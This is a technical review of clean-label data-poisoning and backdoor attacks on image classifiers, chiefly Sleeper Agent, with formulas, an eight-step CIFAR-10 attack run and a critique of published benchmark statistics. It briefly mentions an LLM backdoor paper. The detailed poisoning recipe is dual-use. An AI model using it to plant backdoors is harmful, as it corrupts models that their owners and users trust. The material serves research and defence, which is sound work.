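Gradient Matching works best on a single photograph, and its success rate falls steeply when it has to redirect many at once. A backdoor has to work on nearly every photograph of a class, including ones not yet taken. Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at NeurIPS in 2022, does this with a modified version of Gradient Matching. The task is made easier because all the images it has to redirect share a patch. The similarly named "Sleeper Agents" paper by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is instead about language models deliberately trained with backdoors that persist through safety training, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

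Before Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack called the label-consistent backdoor worked on networks trained from scratch, but its poisons contained the trigger. Another, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, kept the trigger out of the poisons, but the attacker had to know the victim's pretrained network.

### The label-consistent backdoor: a patch on an image that is hard to classify

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the visible-trigger attack BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 patched, mislabeled images were enough to plant the backdoor. But the wrong labels made the poisons detectable. A classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images was used to rank a training set containing 100 poisons by loss. About 20 of the poisons were among the 300 images with the highest loss, and a person checking those images would see the wrong labels.

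The obvious remedy, stamping the patch only on images that already belong to the intended class, hardly works. Even when Tsipras and colleagues patched 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird without the patch, so training does little to make it associate the patch with birds.

Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise before adding the patch. The attacker takes a separately trained network with parameters $\theta$ and looks for a nearby image on which its loss is as high as possible:

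$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le 300}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x',\theta),\,y\big)$$

This is an ordinary adversarial example, but the attacker puts it in the training set instead of using it on a trained model. The bound limits the overall length of the change, not the change to each pixel value. A change of length 300 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would alter each value by about 5.4 out of 255, though individual values can change by much more. The attacker then adds a black-and-white 3 × 3-pixel pattern in a corner and keeps the correct label.

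With 75 such poisons, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The success rate covers test images from every class except the intended one, so this backdoor isn't limited to a single source class.

To check the explanation, Tsipras and colleagues measured the victim's loss on the poisons during training, with and without the pattern. The loss with the pattern was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but it stayed high throughout without the pattern, so the network was classifying these images mainly by the pattern. When the researchers poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network could no longer recognise that class without the pattern.

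Making the images harder to classify is not enough. A little random noise on the poisons usually strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that very noisy images have no strong features left to compete with the pattern, so a weak association between the pattern and the label is enough to classify them. That association fails on a clear photograph at test time. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network must learn to rely on the pattern despite those features.

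The pattern is conspicuous, so the researchers also tried a fainter version that changes each affected pixel value by only 16, which needed at least 300 poisons. Random crops and flips made a pattern in one corner almost useless, so the researchers copied it into all four corners. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern at test time. This raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time. Every poison still contains the trigger, however.

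### The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack: poisons among patched images

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) kept the trigger out of the training data by adapting Feature Collision. Its poisons match the features of images that contain the trigger, rather than those of one target image. For example, a poison that looks like a cat has almost the same features as a dog with a patch on it.

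The attacker needs several poisons, because patched dogs occupy a whole region of feature space. Let $b_k$ be the base images, $z_k$ the poisons made from them, and $\tilde{s}_k$ a set of patched source images. The attacker minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\phi(z_k)-\phi(\tilde{s}_{a(k)})\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_k-b_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ gives the features from the pretrained network and $a(k)$ is the patched image assigned to poison $k$. Each iteration has four steps:

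1. Draw $K$ random source images and paste the patch onto each at a random position.
2. Pair every poison with a nearby patched image in feature space, using each patched image only once.
3. Change the poisons' pixels to bring them closer to their partners.
4. Clip any change that exceeds the bound.

The one-to-one pairing keeps the poisons from clustering around a few patched images. Drawing new images and patch positions each time spreads the poisons across the region of feature space where patched dogs lie, instead of fitting them to particular photographs. When the victim trains a linear classifier on these features, the poisons' "cat" labels pull the boundary across that region. The victim never sees the patch, but the pretrained network already responds to it, and the attacker can calculate that response.

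Saha and colleagues tested the attack on AlexNet, an older image network, with all layers frozen except the last. The victim trained it to distinguish two ImageNet classes, with 800 clean images of the intended class and 100 poisons. Accuracy on patched source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. Because there were only two classes, the model classified the other 56.3% as the intended class. Accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%.

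With 400 poisons, accuracy on patched images fell to 21.4%, compared with 22.3% for the same number of BadNets poisons, so hiding the trigger did little or nothing to weaken the attack under these conditions. The attack was harder on a classifier with 1,000 classes, where 400 poisons redirected 36% of patched images to the intended class and 1,000 poisons redirected 63.4%.

The attack weakened when the victim retrained more of the network. Saha and colleagues made poisons from the features of an earlier layer. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim trained only the final layer and 64.6% when it trained the last three layers from random parameters. In from-scratch training, every layer starts with random parameters, so the region of feature space the attacker aimed at doesn't exist yet.

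Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much both attacks depend on their original conditions. In settings close to those of the original papers, the label-consistent backdoor succeeded 86% of the time and the Hidden Trigger attack 69%. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, with models trained from scratch, the rates were 1.00% and 2.67%.

The two attacks probably failed for different reasons. The label-consistent backdoor had already worked on a network trained from scratch, but the benchmark also applied a bound of 8 to the patch, which made it very faint, and trained the victims with random crops and flips. The Hidden Trigger attack's whole calculation assumes a frozen network, which the benchmark did not use. Even with a pretrained victim, its success rate fell to as low as 18% when a ResNet-18 replaced the AlexNet variant.

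### One gradient for a whole class

Sleeper Agent keeps the Hidden Trigger attack's goal but describes it with gradients instead of features. The attacker takes $K$ source-class images from the training set, adds the patch $p$ to each, and averages the gradients they would produce if they had the intended label:

$$g^s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

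This average replaces the gradient of the single otter photograph. As in Gradient Matching, the attacker perturbs the poisons to maximize the cosine between their gradient and $g^s$.

A rough model shows why the average makes sense. Write the gradient of each patched image as $g_j = c + r_j$, where $c$ is the part all patched images share and $r_j$ is peculiar to image $j$. If the peculiar parts are independent, average to zero, and have a mean squared length of $\rho^2$, the average gradient satisfies

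$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g^s\|^2 = \|c\|^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{K}$$

With many images, little remains except the shared part. A small training step of size $\alpha$ along $-c$ lowers the adversarial loss by about $\alpha\|c\|^2$ on average over the class, so it should also lower the loss on photographs the attacker has never seen. Unrelated photographs without a patch have a much smaller shared part, which is consistent with Gradient Matching's poor results on many targets.

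But the shared part contains more than the patch, because all the images are dogs with the intended label "cat". The network could therefore lower the adversarial loss by classifying every dog as a cat. That would ruin the backdoor, because the owner would notice that the network no longer recognised dogs.

A logistic regression on images with three values shows how training can separate the two effects. The first value is high in dogs, the second is high in cats, and the third is high only in images with a patch, while 0 is neutral for each. The weights are (−1, 1, 0), and a positive score means "cat". An ordinary dog is (2, 0, 0) and a patched dog is (2, 0, 2). Both score −2, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 12%.

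The patched dog with the label "cat" would produce the gradient −0.88 × (2, 0, 2) = (−1.76, 0, −1.76). The gradient of an ordinary cat, (0, 2, 0), is at right angles to this. If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.5, the cat can become (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The classifier still classifies it as a cat, with a probability of 73%, and its gradient is −0.27 × (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) = (−0.13, −0.40, −0.13). The change raises the alignment between the cat's gradient and the patched dog's from 0 to 0.43.

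A training step of size $s$ on this poison raises both the first and the third weight by 0.13$s$. A step on one clean dog, whose gradient is (0.24, 0, 0), lowers the first weight by 0.24$s$, which more than cancels the poison's increase. Nothing in the clean data affects the third weight, so it keeps rising. If it passes 1, the patched dog's score becomes positive and the classifier labels it a cat, while an ordinary dog still has a score near −2.

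In this linear model, the poison has to contain a copy of the patch at a quarter of its strength. A deep network gives the attacker more freedom, because small changes spread over the whole image can affect the same weights as the patch without resembling it. Sleeper Agent's objective doesn't require the poisons to contain the patch, and the bound keeps the patch from being plainly visible in them.

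Souri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that the clean images don't completely cancel the unwanted effect. With a ResNet-18, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on unpatched images of the source class fell from 92.36% to 91.50%. With two other architectures, accuracy also fell more on the source class than overall. These differences are all small enough that an owner would be unlikely to notice them.

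### Patch position, choice of images and retraining

Gradient matching produces a weak backdoor when applied directly to a whole class. Souri and colleagues strengthened the backdoor by varying the patch's position, choosing the base images and retraining the surrogate. They tested combinations of these changes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
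|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions, retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions, selected base images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining, selected base images | 85.27% |

If the patch is always in the same corner, the attacker estimates the adversarial gradient for that corner alone, and the poisons can depend on how one surrogate responds to colours at particular pixels. Averaging over positions favours features that respond to the patch wherever it is, and these are more likely to develop in another network too. A patch in the middle of a small picture may also cover part of the animal, which may make the attack easier. Covering the animal can't explain the attack's success by itself, because a clean network hardly ever assigned patched images to the intended class.

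The cosine objective measures only the direction of the poisons' gradient, but a well-aligned gradient has little effect on the victim if it is very small, especially when clean images in the same batch have opposing gradients. Sleeper Agent therefore computes the gradient of every image in the intended class on the trained surrogate and chooses those with the largest gradients as the base images to perturb.

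In the three-value example, an image's gradient is its values multiplied by the classifier's error. If the classifier gives a cat image a 99% probability of being a cat, the error is 0.01. If it gives 60%, the error is 0.40, so training on that image moves the weights about 40 times as far, assuming both images are equally bright. The attacker therefore tends to choose cat images that are hard for the surrogate to classify. The label-consistent backdoor also used hard images, but its attacker made them by altering ordinary ones.

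Retraining corrects a mismatch between the surrogate and the victim. In Gradient Matching, the surrogate is trained without poisons, but the victim trains on them from the first epoch. As the victim learns to fit the poisons, their gradients change and may no longer point in the direction the attacker intended. In Sleeper Agent, the attacker regularly pauses the optimization, retrains the surrogate on the dataset with the current poisons included, and continues optimizing with the new parameters. The poisons are then optimized against a network that has already learned from an earlier version of them.

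Retraining alone raises the success rate of the version with random positions by about 25 percentage points, and selecting the images alone raises it by about 30. Together they raise it by 51, nearly the sum of the two, which suggests that they fix mostly separate problems. The success rate was 70.66% with two retrainings, 85.27% with four and 86.48% with eight, so Souri and colleagues used four.

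They also tracked the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient during the victim's training. It was much higher for the full attack than for the version without selection and retraining, which supports the explanation that these two steps work by improving alignment on the victim itself. However, the measurement covers only the poisons, unlike Geiping and colleagues' measurement of whole batches, so it doesn't show whether the poisons' gradient outweighs that of the clean images.

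### One run on CIFAR-10

Suppose the attacker wants patched dogs classified as cats. The patch is a square of 8 × 8 coloured pixels. A full run with a ResNet-18 then goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate for 40 epochs on the clean training set.
2. Using the surrogate, they compute the training gradient of each of the 5,000 cats, and take the 500 with the longest gradients as base images.
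3. They add a random perturbation of at most 16 to every pixel value of these images.
4. They paste the patch at random positions on dogs from the training set and compute the average gradient with the label "cat".
5. They randomly crop and flip the poisons, compute the poisons' gradient, and adjust the perturbations with one step of signed Adam to improve the alignment, staying within the bound.
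6. They repeat the optimization for 250 steps. After steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, they retrain the surrogate for 40 epochs on the training set with the current poisons in it, and recompute the adversarial gradient at its new parameters.
7. They release the 500 finished poisons, all with the label "cat". The victim trains a new ResNet-18 from random parameters for 80 epochs on the full dataset, with random crops and flips.
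8. After training, the attacker adds the patch to photographs of dogs that were not in the training set.

The last 50 optimization steps use a surrogate trained on the poisons from step 200. The attacker trains the surrogate for 200 epochs in total, five times as many as for a single clean surrogate. This still takes far less computation than MetaPoison, and Souri and colleagues ran these experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

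Souri and colleagues chose the pairs of classes at random. The success rate averaged 85.27% but varied widely between pairs. The choice of patch seems to matter little, since the average was 82.05% in 24 further runs, each with its own randomly generated patch and a random pair of classes.

The two earlier attacks did far worse than Sleeper Agent when Souri and colleagues compared all three. They used the same pairs of classes, a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16 for each attack, and trained every victim model from scratch.

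| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent backdoor | 2.78% | 3.50% | 4.70% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack | 3.50% | 3.76% | 5.02% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% |

The comparison is fair to the Hidden Trigger attack as a test of whether it works outside transfer learning, though its developers never claimed that it does. It is harsher on the label-consistent backdoor. That attack originally used larger perturbations, which Sleeper Agent had to make fainter to stay within the bound. Sleeper Agent also used the benchmark's code for the attack, which puts the patch in only one corner. In Tsipras and colleagues' own tests, random crops and flips made that arrangement almost useless. The four-corner version might have done better.

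Both the label-consistent backdoor and Sleeper Agent still serve as baselines, for example in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026).

### Fewer poisons and fainter perturbations

An attacker who can alter only 50 images, or 1% of the cat images, can still plant a backdoor that works some of the time. The success rates below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16.

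| Poisons | Share of the training set | Attack success rate | Patched images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% | 61.04% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% | 40.07% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% | 22.77% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% | 15.88% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.27% | 12.96% |

Souri and colleagues list the 400-image budget as 0.6% of the training set, but 400 of 50,000 images is 0.8%. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 poisons doubles the success rate, while doubling it from 250 to 500 adds only about 13 percentage points.

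With 50 poisons, the network assigned about 14% of the patched images to a class that was neither the correct one nor the intended one. With 500 poisons, it did so for less than 2%. Some of the errors at the smallest budget may therefore occur because the patch covers the object, an effect that a fully developed backdoor overrides.

The perturbation bound matters more. With 500 poisons, the success rate was 37.32% at a bound of 8, 55.75% at 10, 63.31% at 12, 78.03% at 14 and 85.27% at 16. The rate was still rising at 16, so that bound is no larger than the attack needs. An attacker who keeps to a bound of 8 in case people inspect the images loses more than half of the successes.

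Smaller patches also weaken the attack. With a patch of 6 × 6 pixels, the success rate was 64.78%, even with the bound raised to 20.

### Victims with another architecture

The rates above come from victims with the surrogate's architecture but different random parameters. Without retraining, using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised the rate from 63.49% to 74.81%. Retraining a single surrogate four times took a similar amount of network training and raised the rate to 85.27%. Combining four surrogates with four retrainings gave 88.45%.

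Retraining doesn't solve the problem of an unknown architecture. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Surrogates | Retrainings | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the victim's architecture | 4 | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18 | 4 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s | 0 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
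| Four networks, victim's architecture excluded | 0 | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, victim's architecture included | 0 | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on the other two architectures. The mean of the two rates is 30.53%, not the 29.86% that Souri and colleagues print. Ensembles that excluded the victim's architecture raised the average to 53–58%. The upper figure is high largely because the ResNet-18 victim is a smaller version of the ResNet-34s in the ensemble, so the ensemble still included the victim's architecture family.

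Sleeper Agent loses more of its effect on MobileNet-V2 than triggerless Gradient Matching does. At the same bound and budget, the Gradient Matching poisons that He and colleagues made on a ResNet-18 lost only a few percentage points on MobileNet-V2. This may be because a backdoor depends on how a network represents an unfamiliar patch, and architectures may differ more in that than in how they represent an ordinary photograph. Repeated retraining might also make the poisons more specific to one architecture. Souri and colleagues didn't test this, since their only black-box results without retraining are for ensembles.

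The choice of surrogate also matters. In a separate test, poisons made on a VGG11 succeeded 57.47% of the time on a ResNet-18, much more often than poisons made on a ResNet-18 did on a VGG11. An attacker with only one surrogate might do considerably better than 30%, but one pair of architectures isn't enough to show which to choose.

### ImageNet

Sleeper Agent succeeded on 44% of patched ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 and 41% with a MobileNet-V2, using a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 16. The attacker started from a public pretrained network and retrained it twice. Without retraining, the rate for the ResNet-18 was 22%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time.

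The patch measured 30 × 30 pixels in an image of 224 × 224. Changing its size or the other limits on the attacker had the following effects on the ResNet-18:

| Patch | Bound | Poison budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 16 | 0.05% | 38% |
| 25 × 25 | 24 | 0.05% | 52% |
| 30 × 30 | 16 | 0.05% | 44% |
| 45 × 45 | 16 | 0.05% | 50.5% |
| Standard patch | 8 | 0.05% | 28% |
| Standard patch | 16 | 0.025% | 27.33% |

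A looser bound made up for a smaller patch, and halving either the bound or the budget cut the success rate by less than half. Differences of a few points mean little, since the standard error of the 44% figure is almost seven points.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet drops by about two points for the ResNet-18 and three for the MobileNet-V2, which is surprisingly large for an attack that alters one image in 2,000. The clean figures have no error bars and appear to come from the public pretrained networks, while the researchers trained the poisoned networks themselves. Some of the drop, perhaps most of it, may therefore be due to differences in training rather than the poisons.

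### Poisons from every class

In the standard attack, all the poisons are images of cats. An attacker might be unable to obtain or alter 500 images of one class, and an unusual number of strange cat images could attract attention. Souri and colleagues therefore chose the images with the largest gradients from the whole training set, regardless of class. Every poison kept its correct label, so most did not have the label the attacker wanted the model to give patched images. The attack succeeded on 41.9% of patched images with 500 poisons and 66.51% with 1,500.

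The three-value example shows one way a correctly labeled dog can teach a network to see patched dogs as cats. The attacker lowers the third value of an ordinary dog by 0.5, which gives (2, 0, −0.5), and keeps the label "dog". The gradient is 0.12 × (2, 0, −0.5) = (0.24, 0, −0.06), so a training step of size $s$ raises the third weight by 0.06$s$. The classifier learns that the opposite of the patch indicates a dog, which in a linear model also means that the patch indicates a cat.

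The effect is less than half of the 0.13$s$ from the perturbed cat, because the classifier has less to learn from a dog it already recognises. This matches the direction of the results, in which 500 poisons from the intended class gave a success rate about 19 points higher than three times as many from mixed classes.

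## How is success measured, and how far can the published numbers be trusted?

On CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching succeeds about 90% of the time and Sleeper Agent about 85%, but the two figures average over different things. Gradient Matching uses no trigger and targets one photograph, so each trained network gives a single result, which is whether it assigns that photograph to the intended class. To get a rate, researchers have to repeat the attack on other targets, train several networks on each poisoned dataset, or both. Sleeper Agent uses a patch as its trigger, and researchers can get a rate from one network by adding the patch to all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of the source class.

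Testing a backdoor on many images can make its success rate look more precise than it is. If a network assigns 85% of 1,000 patched images to the intended class, the choice of images adds an error of only about one percentage point. But all 1,000 results depend on the same network, poisons and pair of classes. The rate varies so much between runs that Souri and colleagues report a standard error of 5.9 points for their average of 85.27%.

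### What counts as a success

An attack of either kind counts as successful only if the network outputs the class the attacker intended. Someone who wants a scanner to pass a bag as safe gains nothing if the scanner mistakes the bag for a different dangerous object. Counting every error would also inflate success rates, because a poisoned network usually stops recognising the target before it starts to output the intended class, as Geiping and colleagues note. For Sleeper Agent with 50 poisons, counting every error would raise the success rate from 24.71% to 38.96%.

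A success rate also means little without the network's accuracy on clean images. A network that labels every image "cat" would score 100% for any attack with cats as the intended class, but it would be useless as a classifier. Souri and colleagues therefore report accuracy on all clean test images and, separately, on clean images of the source class, where a backdoor is most likely to cause a noticeable drop. For a triggerless attack, changing the prediction for one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images moves accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so clean accuracy can only rule out side effects.

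Clean accuracy also shows whether the victim network is accurate enough that someone would use it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the victims from earlier papers, the small AlexNet variant used to test Feature Collision reached only 73.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.96% for a ResNet-18 trained with random crops and flips.

### Why eight retrainings are not eight cases

In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Gradient Matching succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 45 of 100 trials. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $N$ independent trials, the standard error is

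$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{100}}\approx 0.050$$

or five percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 35% and 55%. If two attacks each have an error of five points, the difference between them has an error of about seven, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. This is roughly true in the benchmark's from-scratch tests, because each trial has its own randomly drawn target and base images and a newly trained network. Geiping and colleagues instead draw ten cases and train eight networks on each poisoned dataset, which gives 80 results. But the eight networks in a case share a target and poisons, so if the target is easy to attack, all eight will probably misclassify it.

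Suppose the chance of success differs from case to case, with mean $p$ and variance $V$. With $n$ cases and $m$ networks per case, the squared standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{V}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)-V}{nm}$$

Training more networks per case shrinks only the second term. If half of the cases always succeed and the other half never do, $V$ is 0.25 and the second term is zero. Ten cases then give an error of 16 points, however many networks the researchers train per case. If every case instead had the same 50% chance of success, $V$ would be zero and 80 networks would give an error of 5.6 points.

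Data from Xu and colleagues show that real attacks are closer to the first situation. Their 900 Gradient Matching attacks on aeroplanes, described earlier, had an average success rate of 78.94%. If every attack had had that chance of success on each network, all eight networks would have output the intended class in about 15% of the attacks, and at most three would have done so in about 1%. In fact, all eight did so in 58.67% of the attacks, and at most three did so in 17.44%.

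Geiping and colleagues allow for this by calculating their standard errors from the ten case averages. Their 32.5% success rate for poisons made without data augmentation has a standard error of 12.27 points. Eighty independent trials would have given an error of 5.2 points, so the 80 results are about as precise as 15 independent trials. The 91.25% success rate with augmentation is about as precise as 21 trials would give.

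Ten cases also cover little of CIFAR-10, which has 90 ordered pairs of classes. Cars are the target in three of the ten, while birds, deer, horses and ships are never the target. Geiping and colleagues tuned the attack on separate cases and tested different versions of it on the same ten, which makes the comparisons between versions fairer. But if those ten happen to be unusually easy or hard, the results for every version are affected. The researchers encourage others to draw new cases, and to draw more than ten if they have the computing power.

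The Bullseye Polytope success rates are also uncertain. Aghakhani and colleagues tested poisons for 50 frog images on eight networks, which gives 400 results. A success rate of 42.5% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points if all 400 results were independent, and 7 points if the attack on each frog image either succeeded on all eight networks or failed on all eight. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from testing only one pair of classes.

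### Old attacks under new conditions

Before running their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of four earlier attacks and then changed one condition at a time. For each trial, they randomly chose the target, the base images and one of ten pretrained networks. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden Trigger attack |
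|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalized pixel values, crops and flips, stochastic gradient descent | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (no change) | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim with an architecture the attacker did not use | 4 | 16 | 86 (no change) | 2 |
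| Target photograph mirrored at test time | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Two entries stayed the same because the original tests already met the condition. Almost every other change weakened the attacks, often so much that they rarely worked. Mirroring the target is a mild test of whether an attack would still work on a new photograph of the same object, and Feature Collision failed it in 93 of 100 trials.

The exception is Convex Polytope, which did better when the victim's network had been trained on a different dataset. The attacker still had access to the victim's network in that test, so the result doesn't measure how well the poisons transfer to other networks.

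Some of the conclusions are stronger than the data supports. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that stochastic gradient descent makes networks much harder to poison than Adam, the optimizer used in earlier papers. When both tests included normalization and augmentation, Convex Polytope's success rate did fall from 37% with Adam to 12% with stochastic gradient descent. But Feature Collision's rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feature Collision's drop from 92% seems to come from the normalization and augmentation instead.

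They also write that success rates change dramatically when researchers choose the classes at random instead of using the original pairs. In their own figures, the rate rose from 80% to 92% for Feature Collision and from 83% to 88% for Convex Polytope, though the five-point difference for Convex Polytope is well within the error.

The published figures are not always consistent. The main text gives 19.09% for Convex Polytope, but the appendix gives 12%. The Hidden Trigger attack has a baseline of 69% in most comparisons, but the difference listed in a test with another patch implies a baseline of 59%. If 59% is right, the smaller perturbation bound had no effect on this attack.

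Dataset size has a large effect even when the share of poisons stays the same. Poisons make up 1% of the training set in every row below, and rates are in per cent.

| Poisons and training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden Trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 of 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
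| 500 of 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Convex Polytope does far better than Feature Collision on 500 images, about as well on 20,000 and far worse on 50,000. A paper that tested both attacks at only one size could therefore have found either one better, depending on the size. The published errors imply only about 50 trials per figure for most of these attacks, but the changes are much too large to be due to chance.

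A backdoor's success rate also depends on its trigger. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded 86% of the time with a 3 × 3 pixel patch and 100% of the time with an 8 × 8 patch. The same backdoor succeeded only 2% of the time with the Hidden Trigger attack's coloured pattern, shrunk to 3 × 3 pixels. If two backdoors use different patches, the difference in their success rates may therefore be mostly due to the patches.

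### The benchmark

The benchmark gives every attack the same randomly drawn targets and base images, a perturbation bound of 8 and one known network. Backdoors may use any 5 × 5 pixel patch. The standard test has 100 trials.

In the transfer-learning tests, the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains a new linear classifier on it. For CIFAR-10, the network is pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the fine-tuning set has 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. For TinyImageNet, the network is pretrained on the first 100 classes, and the victim adapts it to the other 100, with 250 poisons. In the white-box version, the victim uses the same network as the attacker. In the black-box version, Schwarzschild and colleagues average the results over two networks whose architectures differ from the attacker's.

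The from-scratch tests allow 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is an average over three architectures, including the attacker's. The TinyImageNet test uses one architecture and only 25 trials to save computation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
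|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient Matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.00% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger attack | 10% | 9.5% | 1.67% (printed as 2.67%) | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

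The printed average for the Hidden Trigger attack is wrong. The attack succeeded in 0%, 4% and 1% of trials on the three architectures, which averages 1.67%. Geiping and colleagues reprint these rates with the same wrong average. The error doesn't change the ranking, since every attack except Gradient Matching has a success rate close to zero in this test.

Bullseye Polytope leads by more than 50 percentage points in both white-box tests, but its success rate drops by about nine tenths when the victim uses a different network. In that setting, the Hidden Trigger attack has a slightly higher rate on CIFAR-10, at 9.5%. Aghakhani and colleagues nonetheless cite the benchmark as showing that their attack outperforms all others in linear transfer learning. The benchmark's appendix would support that claim, because it lists the Hidden Trigger attack at 4% in the same test. The appendix also lists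 lower rates than the main table for Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and the label-consistent backdoor, and the differences are not explained.

Rates this low are also close to what clean networks would produce by accident. The two black-box victims misclassify about 23% of CIFAR-10 test images without poisoning. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen target would be assigned to the intended class about 2.5% of the time. Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% is clearly above that, but a rate of 3% or 4% is hard to distinguish from no effect.

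The black-box test puts Bullseye Polytope at a disadvantage because it allows only one surrogate. Aghakhani and colleagues designed the attack for an ensemble, and their own linear-transfer tests used 18 surrogates and perturbations about three times as large as those in the black-box test. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an ensemble can help a lot. With 250 poisons in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, Feature Collision succeeded on unseen networks 17% of the time with one surrogate and 69% with several. That budget is extreme, though, because it covers every image of the intended class.

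The larger budget also reverses the order of the two oldest attacks. In the white-box test, Convex Polytope succeeds more often than Feature Collision with 25 poisons (33% to 22%) but less often with 250 (49% to 93%).

When the model is trained from scratch, Gradient Matching has a much higher success rate than Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 (26% against 2.33%). Its rate is lower on TinyImageNet (32% against 44%), but that gap may be due to chance.

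The larger share of poisons may help explain why Bullseye Polytope works on TinyImageNet at all, but it can't be the full explanation. The 250 poisons are half of a TinyImageNet class, while 500 are only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class. But when Xu and colleagues used 50 poisons on TinyImageNet, also a tenth of a class, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded about 62% of the time. They attacked photographs of only one class, with two intended classes, so their average may not hold for the whole dataset.

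Measured success rates can differ even when the set of trials is fixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 25% for Gradient Matching on MobileNet-V2, while Geiping and colleagues measured 36% on the same benchmark. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it may come from randomness in making the poisons and training the networks.

### How much depends on the photograph

An average of 79% could mean that every photograph is fairly easy to attack, or that most are very easy and some are nearly immune. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) examines this distinction.

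They looked for ways to predict the difficulty of a target without running an attack. Their main measure is the consistency score mentioned earlier, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). It is the share of correct predictions that clean networks make for the target over the course of training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(r,e)\text{ with }\hat y_{r,e}=y^t}{R\,E}$$

Here $\hat y_{r,e}$ is the class that network $r$ predicts for the target after epoch $e$, $y^t$ is the target's true label, $R$ is the number of networks and $E$ is the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, so every image received 4,000 predictions. Gradient Matching succeeded in 22% of runs on a photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, or about five errors in 4,000. It succeeded in 90% of runs on a second car, with an EPA of 0.6775, and in 99% on a third, which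 clean networks classified correctly only about 110 times in 4,000.

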